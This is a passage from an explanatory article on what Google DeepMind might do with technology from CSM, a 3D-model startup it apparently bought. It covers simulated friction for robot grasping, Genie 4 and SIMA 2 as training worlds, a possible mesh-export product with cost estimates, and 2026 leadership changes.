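where $N$ is the force from each finger, $\mu$ the friction coefficient, $m$ the mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With $\mu$ = 0.5, each finger has to press with about 2.9 newtons, but if the cup is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.25, the force doubles to 5.9. The two cups can look identical in a video. A physics simulator stores $\mu$ as a number, and developers can vary it thousands of times so that the robot learns to cope with both. Google DeepMind owns such a simulator, MuJoCo. In principle, CSM's tools could turn a photograph of a cup into a mesh for it.

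CSM's staff would still have had to give the mesh its physical properties before a robot could practise on their cups. Cube's output also may not have been sound enough for physics, because other generators' objects often fell apart in Tuan and colleagues' simulation.

Google DeepMind has also been trying Genie for robotics. In one demonstration, the model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot's task and passes the steps as captions to Genie 4, which shows the robot carrying them out. Google DeepMind calls this an "infinite playground for robotics simulations". The demonstration shows that Genie can depict a robot following a plan, but not that a real robot learned anything from the simulation. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* similarly objects that convincing fake worlds don't mean an AI understands the real one.

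Whether pictures are enough to train a robot probably depends on which part of the robot is learning. Air Street Press' *The case for intelligence beyond language* describes how Google DeepMind divides the work between its Gemini Robotics models. One model interprets the scene and plans, and another turns the camera images and the plan into movements. The planner can learn from a video that a robot must open a drawer before putting a spoon in it. A plausible picture is not much help to the model that controls the fingers, which needs accurate information about what happens on contact, where an error of a few millimetres or newtons matters.

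SIMA 2 has a short memory and struggles with long tasks and precise movements, and Genie 4's one-minute sessions give agents little time to practise long tasks. Julian Togelius, a games researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train one system on several games had not succeeded. He said that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games" and was open-minded about the agent's value for robotics.

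No former CSM employee is known to have worked on either project. SIMA 2 came out two months before the sale, so none would be expected in its credits. Its team did thank Volodymyr Mnih, apparently the Vlad Mnih who had invested in CSM, for leadership and support. *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026) reported in November 2026 on a newer robotics model, which has no known connection to CSM.

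Other companies also bought small 3D specialists. World Labs, a world-model startup co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, bought SceniX, and the electric carmaker Rivian bought Third Dimension AI. A carmaker testing driving software needs to know exactly how far away a simulated pedestrian was when the car braked, and a stored 3D scene provides that distance directly.

### 3D objects in Google's products

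Google could also have used CSM's technology for its original purpose, turning images into 3D models. A Gemini app user might upload a drawing of a chair and receive a mesh to open in Blender or 3D-print. CSM had advertised exports to the game Fortnite and parts for computer-aided design, so its staff knew the file requirements of different programs.

Computing costs would not have been much of an obstacle. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that more than 950 million people used the Gemini app each month. If one in a thousand made an object each month, and each object took 30 seconds on one GPU, Google would need about 7,900 GPU-hours a month. At $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $24,000.

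But there is no evidence of such a product. Google DeepMind suggests Genie 4 for filmmaking, education and spatial design, and offers no way to export a mesh from it. Google also couldn't simply have rebranded the public version of Cube, because Tencent owned part of it.

World models could make exports unnecessary for some users, such as a person who wants to wander through a stained-glass landscape for a minute. A furniture shop still needs a mesh, because its sofa has to be 2.1 metres wide every time a customer looks at it. A game studio needs one too, because its players expect a chair to be where they left it an hour ago, and because a phone can draw a finished mesh on its own, whereas Genie needs a data centre for every minute of play. CSM used to serve these customers, and Genie 4 cannot yet replace what they were buying.

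The people who would decide on such a product changed in August 2026, when Demis Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then its chief technology officer, took over, with responsibility for frontier research, the Gemini models, the Gemini app and the developer teams. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a company. Pichai and Hassabis presented the changes as a way to move faster, while Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) placed them in the context of Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Genie 4 team thanked both Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu for their guidance, so the project had support from the old and new leadership, but a 3D export tool would have to compete with Gemini for attention.
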